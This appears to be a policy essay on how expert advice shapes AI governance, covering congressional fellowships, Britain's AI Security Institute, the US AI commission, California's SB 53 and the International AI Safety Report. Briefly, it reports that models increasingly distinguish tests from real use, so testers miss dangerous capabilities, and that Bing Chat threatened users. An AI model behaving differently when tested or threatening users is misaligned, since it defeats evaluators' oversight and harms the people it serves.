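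AAAS could go further and draw lots to decide which openings its fellows may apply for. With 36 fellows and 54 empty places a year, it would need about eight years to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 32% to 42%, the effect found in Brazil, but the programme has already run for half a century.

### Who pays the adviser

Critics of the fellowships have focused on their funding. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, which the article says is run by Meta co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. The couple's other organisation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Moskovitz has identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe,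 and many support limits on selling advanced chips to China.

The article links this money to policy through individual fellows. One worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and her Horizon profile mentions "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but Wagstaff does not list it among the AI provisions of the final act. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the proposal.

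This is weak evidence that the fellow caused the bill, because a senator worried about China might want both an adviser on chips and a law about them. Comparing offices is misleading for the same reason.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write its own rules, and called this a conflict of interest. That description fits Horizon only partly. Horizon does have a link to the industry through Open Philanthropy, which was an early backer of OpenAI, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. But export controls reduce chipmakers' sales, so an industry writing its own rules would be unlikely to start with them. The more plausible worry is that Horizon puts extra staff in Congress behind a donor's beliefs.

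Stretton's description better fits a report about AAAS. Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* relays a Politico story that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were indirectly paying AAAS researchers in Congress while Congress considered AI rules that could affect the companies.

Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, that host offices direct the fellows' work entirely, and that it does not screen applicants for ideology. Fifteen of its fellows had gone to congressional offices, nine Republican and six Democratic, and some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. This is a decent answer to the charge that donors give fellows orders, which nobody has shown. But donors can still have influence by paying for experts on AI and biotechnology, because this changes which subjects an office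 has staff for and therefore which bills it can easily write.

Horizon also says it has many donors from across the political spectrum. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show about $30 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave 39% of that. Another 58% came through three charities that pass on money from donors whose names usually aren't public. Horizon's claim may be true, but outsiders can't check it from these records.

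TechCongress is more specific, saying in a job posting that no funder provides more than 20% of its budget, that funders have no say over which fellows it picks or where they go, and that it serves both parties equally. The three programmes do have some financial ties, however, since Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS.

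Congress would still face private influence if the fellowships ended. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, and that offices without their own experts rely on company briefings. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that privately funded fellowships do more good than harm. He also asked why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

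### Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce

The British government hired its own experts. In April 2023 it announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Hogarth found that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with about 1,500 civil servants, employed only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join.

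Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the science secretary. The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) describes other ties to powerful people. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from Downing Street, where he had run the prime minister's domestic private office. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on its advisory board with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio. An outside group might spend years trying to meet any of them.

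The Taskforce also hired quickly. Within 11 weeks its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI, compared with Rajkumar's three. By the next report the total had reached 150 years, according to Hogarth in *Frontier AI Taskforce*. Combined years are an odd measure because they don't distinguish many beginners from a few veterans, but going from one researcher to a team was a real change. Recruits came from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several non-profits, and the research director, Yarin Gal, kept his post at Oxford. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the team deep access to their models.

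In November 2023, the Taskforce's demonstrations opened the AI Safety Summit, and the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In its third progress report, after almost eight months of work, the Institute said it had begun testing advanced systems before their release. The Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published before a second summit, in Seoul, lists more than 30 technical researchers, a new office in San Francisco, and testing software that the Institute had made freely available.

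This shows how fast a government can build expertise when the prime minister wants it. It is weaker evidence that embedded experts get governments to act on risk findings, because Sunak had decided to act before the Taskforce tested anything. Rajkumar may be an exception, since he arrived before the Taskforce had a chair. Hogarth writes that Rajkumar "materially influenced" much of Britain's investment in AI safety, but does not name a decision that Rajkumar changed.

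The Institute outlived the government that created it. Sunak lost the July 2024 election, and the Institute became the AI Security Institute under a Labour government on 14 February 2025. It may have survived partly because the Taskforce had both access to the prime minister and a home in an ordinary department, with a minister to defend it and a place in the department's accounts. The link to Downing Street has also continued. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* identifies Jade Leung as both the Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser.

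In 2026 Transformer reported that the Institute was exempt from the usual civil service pay limits, which helps it compete with AI companies for staff. Public money pays for the work, and the Taskforce's spending went through the science department's accounts under normal Treasury controls. This meant that no private donor could claim to own the work, although a minister looking for savings could cut its funding.

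The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, describes the Institute's job as building scientific capability inside government and working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before systems are in wide use. He does not mention any power to block a release. The Taskforce's access to models began as a promise from the companies. Paying researchers from public funds addresses the objection about donors, but it does not give them a right to examine a model if its developer refuses.

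## Two commissions whose proposals became law

Only a law could give Britain's AI Security Institute a right to examine companies' models. Legislators considering a law sometimes first appoint a commission, a temporary panel that studies a set question, reports its findings and disbands. As with OTA's assessments, the people who asked for the findings have the power to act on them.

Governments often ignore commissions' findings. The political scientist Jordan Tama studied 51 American commissions on national security, and *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), summarises his results. Governments carried out about half the recommendations of commissions that the executive branch had set up after a crisis, but fully adopted only about 31% where there had been no crisis. Neither of the two panels below followed a crisis,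 so 31% is the fairer comparison.

### The National Security Commission on AI

In March 2018 Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to create a national commission on AI. Congress included the idea in that year's defence act, which set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the act asked for ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security. The commission also had to consider the risks of military use and ethical concerns, but its main instruction was to speed up AI development.

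Members of Congress nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one, according to Wired's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other members included Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, and senior AI specialists from Google and Microsoft. All four companies competed for Pentagon cloud computing contracts.

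Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the commission "extraordinarily conflicted". The commission's executive director, Yll Bajraktari, replied that most commissioners came from outside the technology industry and that lawmakers and agencies had chosen them. Both points are true, but the second is a weak defense because an agency can appoint someone with a conflict of interest.

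### Advice in time for the bill

This commission agreed with the armed services committees to send recommendations in batches during 2020, so that Congress could include them in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Most commissions instead publish one report after working for a year or two.

The first batch arrived in March 2020. Stefanik and Representative Jim Langevin, the Democrat who chaired the relevant House subcommittee, turned it into 11 amendments to the House bill, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021). The final act contained 13 provisions based on the same batch, most about hiring and training people with AI skills. Going from memo to law took about nine months, which is fast for Congress.

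The second batch, of 35 recommendations, reached Congress on 22 July. The House had passed its bill the day before, and the Senate passed its own the day after. Negotiators who merge the two versions generally consider only provisions already in one of them, so a proposal that arrives a few weeks late may have to wait a year for the next annual bill. One of the 35 would have added a classified annex on new technologies to the National Defense Strategy. A committee staffer told Defense Daily that it was not in the bill because its batch "came out too late to be included", and that the committee would look at it for the following year's bill.

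The commission published its 756-page final report in March 2021, with draft bills and executive orders that officials could copy. These drafts completed most of the fourth step, turning a finding into an option. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which the same 2018 act created to advise on cyberattacks, had already turned 54 of its 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation. The 2021 defence act included 22 of the Solarium commission's provisions.

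The cyber commission's staff thought the drafting helped, but one of them told FDD that "having sitting subcommittee chairmen" among the commissioners made the big difference. The AI commission had no sitting legislators and depended on Langevin and Stefanik to push its proposals. Both commissions may also have been lucky. The cyber commission's director, Mark Montgomery, recalled that the pandemic disrupted lobbying in 2020, and that his commission's text was readily available to people who needed material for a defence bill.

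The AI commission stayed open for about six months after its final report. Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* describes the commission's plan to work with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon's AI centre, and above all to get its proposals into the next defence bill. The commission closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later, Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with Bajraktari in charge.

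### Nineteen recommendations in one law

In late 2021, *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, said that the commission's recommendations had become part of "over 190 laws this year alone". The newsletter credited Wired, but Wired's article does not contain that number. It gives the commission's own tally of 19 recommendations in a single law, the 2021 defence act.

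The newsletter's own article also gives the figure of 19, from a former spokesperson for the commission. ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* reports that the commission's closing announcement said "over 19", so the larger figure is probably a typo with an extra zero. It is impossible in any case, because the next defence act, signed in the last days of 2021, was only the 81st law of the Congress that had begun that January (Public Law 117-81, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act*).

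Langevin's count of 13, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is probably consistent with the commission's count. He was counting provisions that came from the first batch, while the commission was counting recommendations anywhere in the act, including some on civilian research.

Later counts are vaguer. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA* reports nearly a dozen amendments in a House committee's version of the 2022 bill. Lamberth (2021), of the Center for a New American Security, found "several" of the commission's recommendations in the final act. At least 19 recommendations became law in the first year, and some more in the second.

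Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020) told the House in *Joint Written Testimony* that the commission had made more than 80 recommendations by September 2020. The 19 in the 2021 act would be at most 24% of them (19 / 80 = 0.24). That is a bit below Tama's 31%, but it covers only the first year, and the 80 include requests to agencies and the late batch. The cyber commission's rate was similar, with 22% of its recommendations implemented after almost a year.

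A count also gives large and small recommendations equal weight. The commission wanted a National AI Research Resource, which would give university researchers computing power and data of the kind mostly held by companies. Congress ordered a task force to plan one. The commission also wanted the government to spend $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research by 2026. In 2023 the commission's former director, Yll Bajraktari, was still asking senators for both (*Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*). Congress had been quicker to make the director of the Pentagon's AI centre report directly to the deputy secretary of defense.

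Governments can also undo what they have adopted. FDD (2025) found that 35% of the cyber commission's recommendations were fully implemented, down from 48% a year earlier, and another 34% were close to implementation. Two weeks earlier, the think tank had written in its other publication that three-quarters "have been implemented", although even those two groups total only 69%. The think tank runs the project that continues the cyber commission's work, so it has a reason to prefer the higher figure, which makes its admission of a reversal more believable.

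### Making the Pentagon answer

Enacting a recommendation also only instructs an agency to act, and most of the commission's advice required action by the Pentagon. Section 247 of the 2022 defence act required the secretary of defense to respond to each recommendation about the department. The text is listed as *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* in ETO AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws.

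Once a year for two years, the secretary had to say whether he intended to carry out each recommendation. If he did, he had to give a timetable and a plan, and list any extra money or powers required. If he thought a recommendation unwise or impractical, he had to explain why. He also had to justify any claim that the department was already doing the same thing under another programme. An office can easily use such a claim to refuse a recommendation without appearing to. The department also had to brief the defence committees every year and tell them how much money each activity received.

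The section applied only to the Pentagon and did not oblige it to accept any recommendation. The reports went to congressional committees, with no requirement to publish them. Even so, a duty to reply shows whether officials considered a recommendation before rejecting it, which Franklin's count of governance documents could not show. It also requires little of an agency, so a group that cannot get a safety measure into a bill might still get a clause that makes an agency explain its refusal.

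### A bill that passes every year

The 2022 defence act was the 61st in 61 years. Congress treats the bill as one that must pass, so a provision in the final version will almost certainly become law. A separate bill on AI would need floor time and a majority in both houses, while an amendment to the defence bill mainly needs the consent of the people negotiating it. At the final vote, a member who dislikes the amendment can oppose it only by voting against the whole bill.

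The same negotiators can remove a provision late and with little explanation. Shortly before the 2026 act passed, they dropped an attempt to override state AI laws, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the defence bill. The 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, runs to 1,259 pages. ETO, the group behind the Georgetown database, counts 37 AI-related sections, while Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen provisions, so experts don't agree on what to count.

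Many of these sections promote the use of AI for tasks such as vehicle maintenance and financial auditing. Others add safeguards. The act bans the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems, with some exceptions, and requires a common method for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. The Pentagon must also tell Congress within 30 days of waiving its review rules for an autonomous weapon.

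Section 1535 comes closest to addressing the worries of people who warn about catastrophe. It creates a committee of senior defence officials to forecast progress towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human mental work, and to write a policy on its risks. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required only one meeting every three months. The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set it up. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that it had, though the Pentagon was not required to announce it.

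The method for assessing models is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its main AI systems. By then developers will have replaced most of the models it uses today. Kraus also doubts that officials will follow the cautious sections in spirit, because the Pentagon's AI strategy holds that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

The defence bill's AI safeguards cover systems that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies buy or use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The safeguards may influence suppliers, but they don't require a company to assess a model before releasing it to the public.

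### Did Congress already want this?

The commission clearly influenced the details of the law. Langevin and Stefanik said openly that their amendments came from its first memo, and the dates fit. The late batch is even better evidence. The staffer gave the date as the reason for leaving out the annex, and a memo's date would not have mattered if Congress had been going to write these provisions anyway. This is one staffer's explanation of one omission, but most cases lack this sort of evidence of instrumental use.

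Congress seems to have chosen the law's aim before the commission began work. Stefanik proposed the commission, spoke at its first session about the need for AI to transform defence, and then sponsored its recommendations. Schmidt told her subcommittee in September 2020, "We want America to win." Congress had asked how to speed up AI, and a panel with that mandate was never likely to recommend slowing down. The commission seems to have chosen many of the means to Congress's end. OTA's polygraph study had a similar effect.

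The final report did discuss risks. In *Joint Written Testimony* (2021), Schmidt, Work and colleagues asked the government to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to test AI systems better, and to discuss with rivals how AI might destabilise a crisis. They also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and wanted the military ready for widespread use of AI by 2025. EPIC, a privacy group, had sued the commission for its records. Its *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) welcomed the commission's proposals for risk assessments and an independent auditor, but pointed out that the report set no binding limits on the use of AI.

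Laws that speed up AI adoption are much easier to pass than laws that restrain it. A training scheme or research fund creates jobs and contracts at a small cost to each taxpayer, while a limit on what companies may release takes money from a few firms that can afford lobbyists. The commission's methods (early batches of proposals, draft text, staff who stay on afterwards) would probably help a proposal for restraint too, but we can infer little from its success rate about whether such a proposal would become law.

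### California after the veto

California's case is closer to restraint. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill covering models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by size and cost regardless of how people used them, and he called for rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. But he agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

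That same month Newsom asked three academic leaders to write a report on how to govern the technology. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, while Yoshua Bengio, one of the draft's reviewers, had supported it. The draft came out in March 2025, and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), followed on 17 June, almost nine months after Newsom's request.

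The report takes no position on any particular bill. It sets out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". Companies should disclose more about their models, and outsiders should be able to check what they disclose. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should draw evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies, as well as from harms that have already happened. This is one answer to the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late.

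Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53. Its early version kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster. In July, after the final report, he added requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the report's main recommendations with the law.

| Recommendation | In SB 53 | Left out |
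|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices, testing, sources of data and effects after release | Large developers publish a safety framework, and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for new models | Sources of data, which a separate state law covers, and most effects after release |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Most other employees |
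| Let outsiders evaluate models, and protect them legally when they do | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Any duty to use them, and the legal protection |
| Collect reports of harm after release | Developers report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, normally within 15 days | Less serious harms |
| Choose thresholds that suit the goal, and keep them up to date | Covers models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for developers that earn over $500 million a year; a state department recommends updates annually | Automatic updates |

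The most important omission is independent checking, which leaves the law weaker on the "verify" part of "trust but verify." An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. The state will often have to rely on a company's own account to learn whether it followed its safety framework. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a developer with revenue above $500 million.

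### What the California report changed

The documents show that the report influenced the wording of SB 53. The new duties appeared in the bill within weeks of the report's final version. The law's opening findings name the working group and closely follow several of its principles, including the idea that policy can "simultaneously protect consumers, leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices". Wiener and Newsom both credited the report. However, citing a report in a law's findings can also be symbolic.

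California would probably have passed some law even without the report. Newsom said in his veto message that he wanted to act, and Wiener was going to try again. Several leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a duty to publish one changed little for them, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. SB 53 also dropped the parts of SB 1047 that developers had fought hardest, including its duty of care and the threat of being sued for breaching it, so Newsom might have signed it anyway.

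The treatment of thresholds suggests that the report influenced the law. Newsom had objected to judging models by their size, yet a year later he signed a bill with the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations. In between, the experts he had chosen, one of whom had opposed SB 1047, wrote that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary". They may have persuaded him or given him a respectable reason to accept something he had rejected. Either way, the report probably made the bill easier to sign, and it gave legislators a version of the law, built on disclosure, that both sides could accept.

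New York is the closest available comparison. Its legislature passed a bill on frontier AI safety in June 2025 without commissioning a report like California's, so legislators did not need one to act. But before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. California's report may therefore have indirectly influenced a second state's law, although the industry was also pressing Hochul to avoid rules that differed from state to state.

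## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report serves more than 30 governments, some of which disagree about whether to regulate AI at all, whereas California's report was mainly for the governor who had asked for it. It reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed that they wanted such a review, and Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. According to the UK government, an interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition followed in February 2026.

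### Who writes it and who comments

According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of just over 30 people wrote the second edition, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The team then sent a full draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the EU and the UN. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the companies that commented. In all, more than 100 experts contributed. The writers used the comments "where appropriate" and had full discretion over the content, so no government could remove a sentence it objected to.

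The UK government says panel members will also "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries" after publication. This may be the most useful part of the design, because some members already work in or near government. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, who can take a finding to ministers from inside government. Brazil nominated a university professor, who may find doing so harder.

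The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Its principles, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), limit it to summarising the scientific literature and assessing the scientific basis of current debates. A report that called for licensing AI developers would probably lose the support of governments that oppose licensing. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) also avoided recommendations, but it gave Congress options. The report by Bengio and colleagues surveys safeguards but does not develop them into proposals that a particular ministry could adopt, so officials have to do that themselves.

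### Attempts to reach busy officials

The team has tried to make the report faster and easier to use. It began publishing short "Key Updates" between editions, and Bengio and the two lead writers explained why in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The first update (International AI Safety Report, 2025), on capabilities and risks, came out on 15 October 2025. A second, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November.

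The 2026 edition has a summary for policymakers and a one-page list of what changed over the previous year. It also uses scenarios from the OECD and work by the Forecasting Research Institute to give officials a more specific idea of what might happen. It covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered.

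Choosing which number to put in a summary is still difficult. According to the list of changes, AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before. METR's 12-hour estimate for February 2026, the month of publication, is for tasks that AI completes only about half the time. The two figures are consistent, but an official who read only the report would have thought AI much less capable. At the pace METR found, the length of these tasks also doubles about four times between annual editions.

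### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues want to help policymakers decide whether to act early or wait, an "evidence dilemma" that the California report also addressed. They say one danger of acting early is that governments may entrench measures that do not work.

Whether a government should act now or wait for proof depends partly on how likely the danger is to strike before the proof arrives. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, in which case it will cause a £30 billion disaster unless the government adopts a £1 billion safety rule in time. The government can adopt the rule now, or wait and adopt it only if research proves that the danger is real. If a real danger has a 50% chance of striking before the proof arrives, waiting has an expected cost of £1.55 billion (0.1 × (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 1)), so acting now is cheaper. If that chance is only 20%, waiting has an expected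 cost of £0.68 billion and is the better choice. The two options have the same expected cost when the chance is about 31%.

People can agree about how likely and how bad a disaster is but disagree about whether to act now, because they expect proof at different times. Waiting also may not produce clear proof. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers can miss dangerous capabilities before release.

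### When asking for evidence means delay

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments that wait for evidence before regulating may get less of it. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing a type of model. But it is a reason to speed up process rules, such as a duty to assess risks and report incidents, because these produce the missing evidence.

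Companies have little reason to volunteer information about risks. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

The argument works well in the example above. Suppose a reporting rule costs £0.1 billion and produces the proof sooner, so that if the danger is real, the chance of it striking before the proof arrives falls from 50% to 20%. Reporting and then waiting has an expected cost of £0.78 billion, less than either adopting the full safety rule now or waiting without the reports.

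Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures and check which ones seven jurisdictions had adopted by February 2025. The EU had at least partly adopted 14. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. California's SB 53, passed later that year, consists largely of process rules.

They also argue that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They also quote a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which. They add that five of the seventeen researchers behind a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose.

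The tobacco comparison has limits. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry was trying to cast doubt on it. There is much less evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, so someone can honestly ask for more. Casper and colleagues make a better argument about harms without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record made engineers more willing to neglect warnings. Requiring past harm as proof would rule out action on any new kind of disaster until one had happened.

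The 2024 article had asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". In July 2025 the same seventeen researchers and three people who had worked on the California report went further. They accepted that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty, and this time they listed their ties to companies. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, track harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also suggested agreeing in advance which evidence would trigger which response, a plan that people could support even if they disagreed about whether or when the evidence would arrive.

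The remaining dispute is fairly narrow. Both groups want rules that produce evidence, and both accept that uncertainty can count against an expensive or restrictive measure. They disagree about how much it should count, which depends partly on whether the harm is likely to come before the proof. Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, the first authors on the two sides, helped write the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, which may help explain why the report presents the dilemma fairly and does not resolve it.

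### What governments did with it

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes itself on its website as "already shaping debates and informing evidence-based decisions", but does not name any of those decisions there.

Conceptual use is easier to find. The Singapore Consensus, a list of safety research priorities that scientists agreed on in 2025, builds on the report. People also carried its ideas into rule-making. Bommasani and Scott Singer, listed first and second on the California report, were in the writing group for the international report's 2026 edition. Bengio reviewed the California draft and chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The international report may therefore have influenced both SB 53 and the European code, but these experts would have held much the same views without it.

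Citations are weaker evidence of influence. Australia's industry department publishes a summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, which shows at least that someone in the department has handled the report. China Daily, a state newspaper, stressed that the report highlighted China's AI safety framework and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. This looks like symbolic use, since China had adopted the framework before the report came out. Neither example shows that the report changed a decision.

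The AI summits were the report's most important audience, and their record is discouraging. The firmest promises came at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks, though that summit had received only the interim version. The Paris summit in February 2025 received the full report but did less about safety, and Britain and the United States did not sign even its general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a wider shift in attention that year from AI's risks to its benefits, both at Paris and at the G7.

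Timing may have been part of the problem. The AI Safety Institute published the 2025 edition on 29 January, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. Diplomats have usually settled much of a summit's text by then. The American commission on AI similarly lost a proposal because it sent a batch of recommendations too late. But government nominees had seen drafts of the AI report, so its main findings could not have surprised every delegation.

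Politics explains the change in the American position on AI risk better than scientific evidence does. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) contrasts the speeches of two American vice presidents. At Bletchley in 2023, Kamala Harris wanted governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In Paris, J. D. Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". Between the two speeches, the scientific evidence had become fuller, but the United States had elected a new president.

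The United States had backed the 2025 edition, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to back the next one, and it is missing from the 2026 list of countries with panel nominees. Losing American support matters more than losing any other country's, because the American government has the most direct power over most of the leading AI companies. Other governments could still use the report, and India featured it at its AI Impact Summit that February. In a foreword to the report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw noted that it covered model testing and capability thresholds, and added that India also needed fair access to data and computing power.

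### What line-by-line approval would add

The UK government based the report's guiding principles partly on those of bodies such as the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But it did not copy the IPCC's most distinctive step, in which government delegates approve a climate assessment's summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists who wrote the assessment attend and can refuse changes that contradict the full report.

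This approval process makes officials read every sentence, and a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it at the next negotiation. Bommasani notes that the IPCC's six assessments were closely tied to climate agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol. The process is also slow, with a full assessment roughly every five years, and it allows some censorship. Because approval requires consensus, a few determined governments can hold up a sentence they dislike. In one 2014 summary, for example, governments cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income.

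A five-year cycle would be too slow to be useful for AI. Governments might manage to approve just a short summary each year, but any that oppose regulation could try to weaken the text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed, as a compromise, that an advisory council amend and approve a UN panel's reports by a two-thirds majority. No single country could then block a finding, but such a majority could change a correct one, and the outvoted countries would have no reason to feel bound by the result.

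Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis of the evidence, but he wants scientists to agree first on what it means for policy, and says nobody has a proper process for that. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take this on. This would help officials who now hear contradictory experts, but it would not commit any government to the conclusions, and AI companies help fund the conference.

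### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Britain supported the panel but urged its members to publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

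Bengio also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers more topics than the International AI Safety Report, including human rights, education and farming. The panel warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and it describes much the same evidence dilemma. The warning should be more credible when a second body repeats it, but less so when the same person leads both.

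The panel also avoids recommendations to keep its work from becoming politicised, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told reporters that leaders could no longer claim that they lacked scientific data. Making it harder for leaders to plead ignorance is a modest but real use for such a report.

Governments received the report five days before they met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, leaving little time to turn it into proposals. The United States took part only at the working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The panel's next annual report is meant to inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027.

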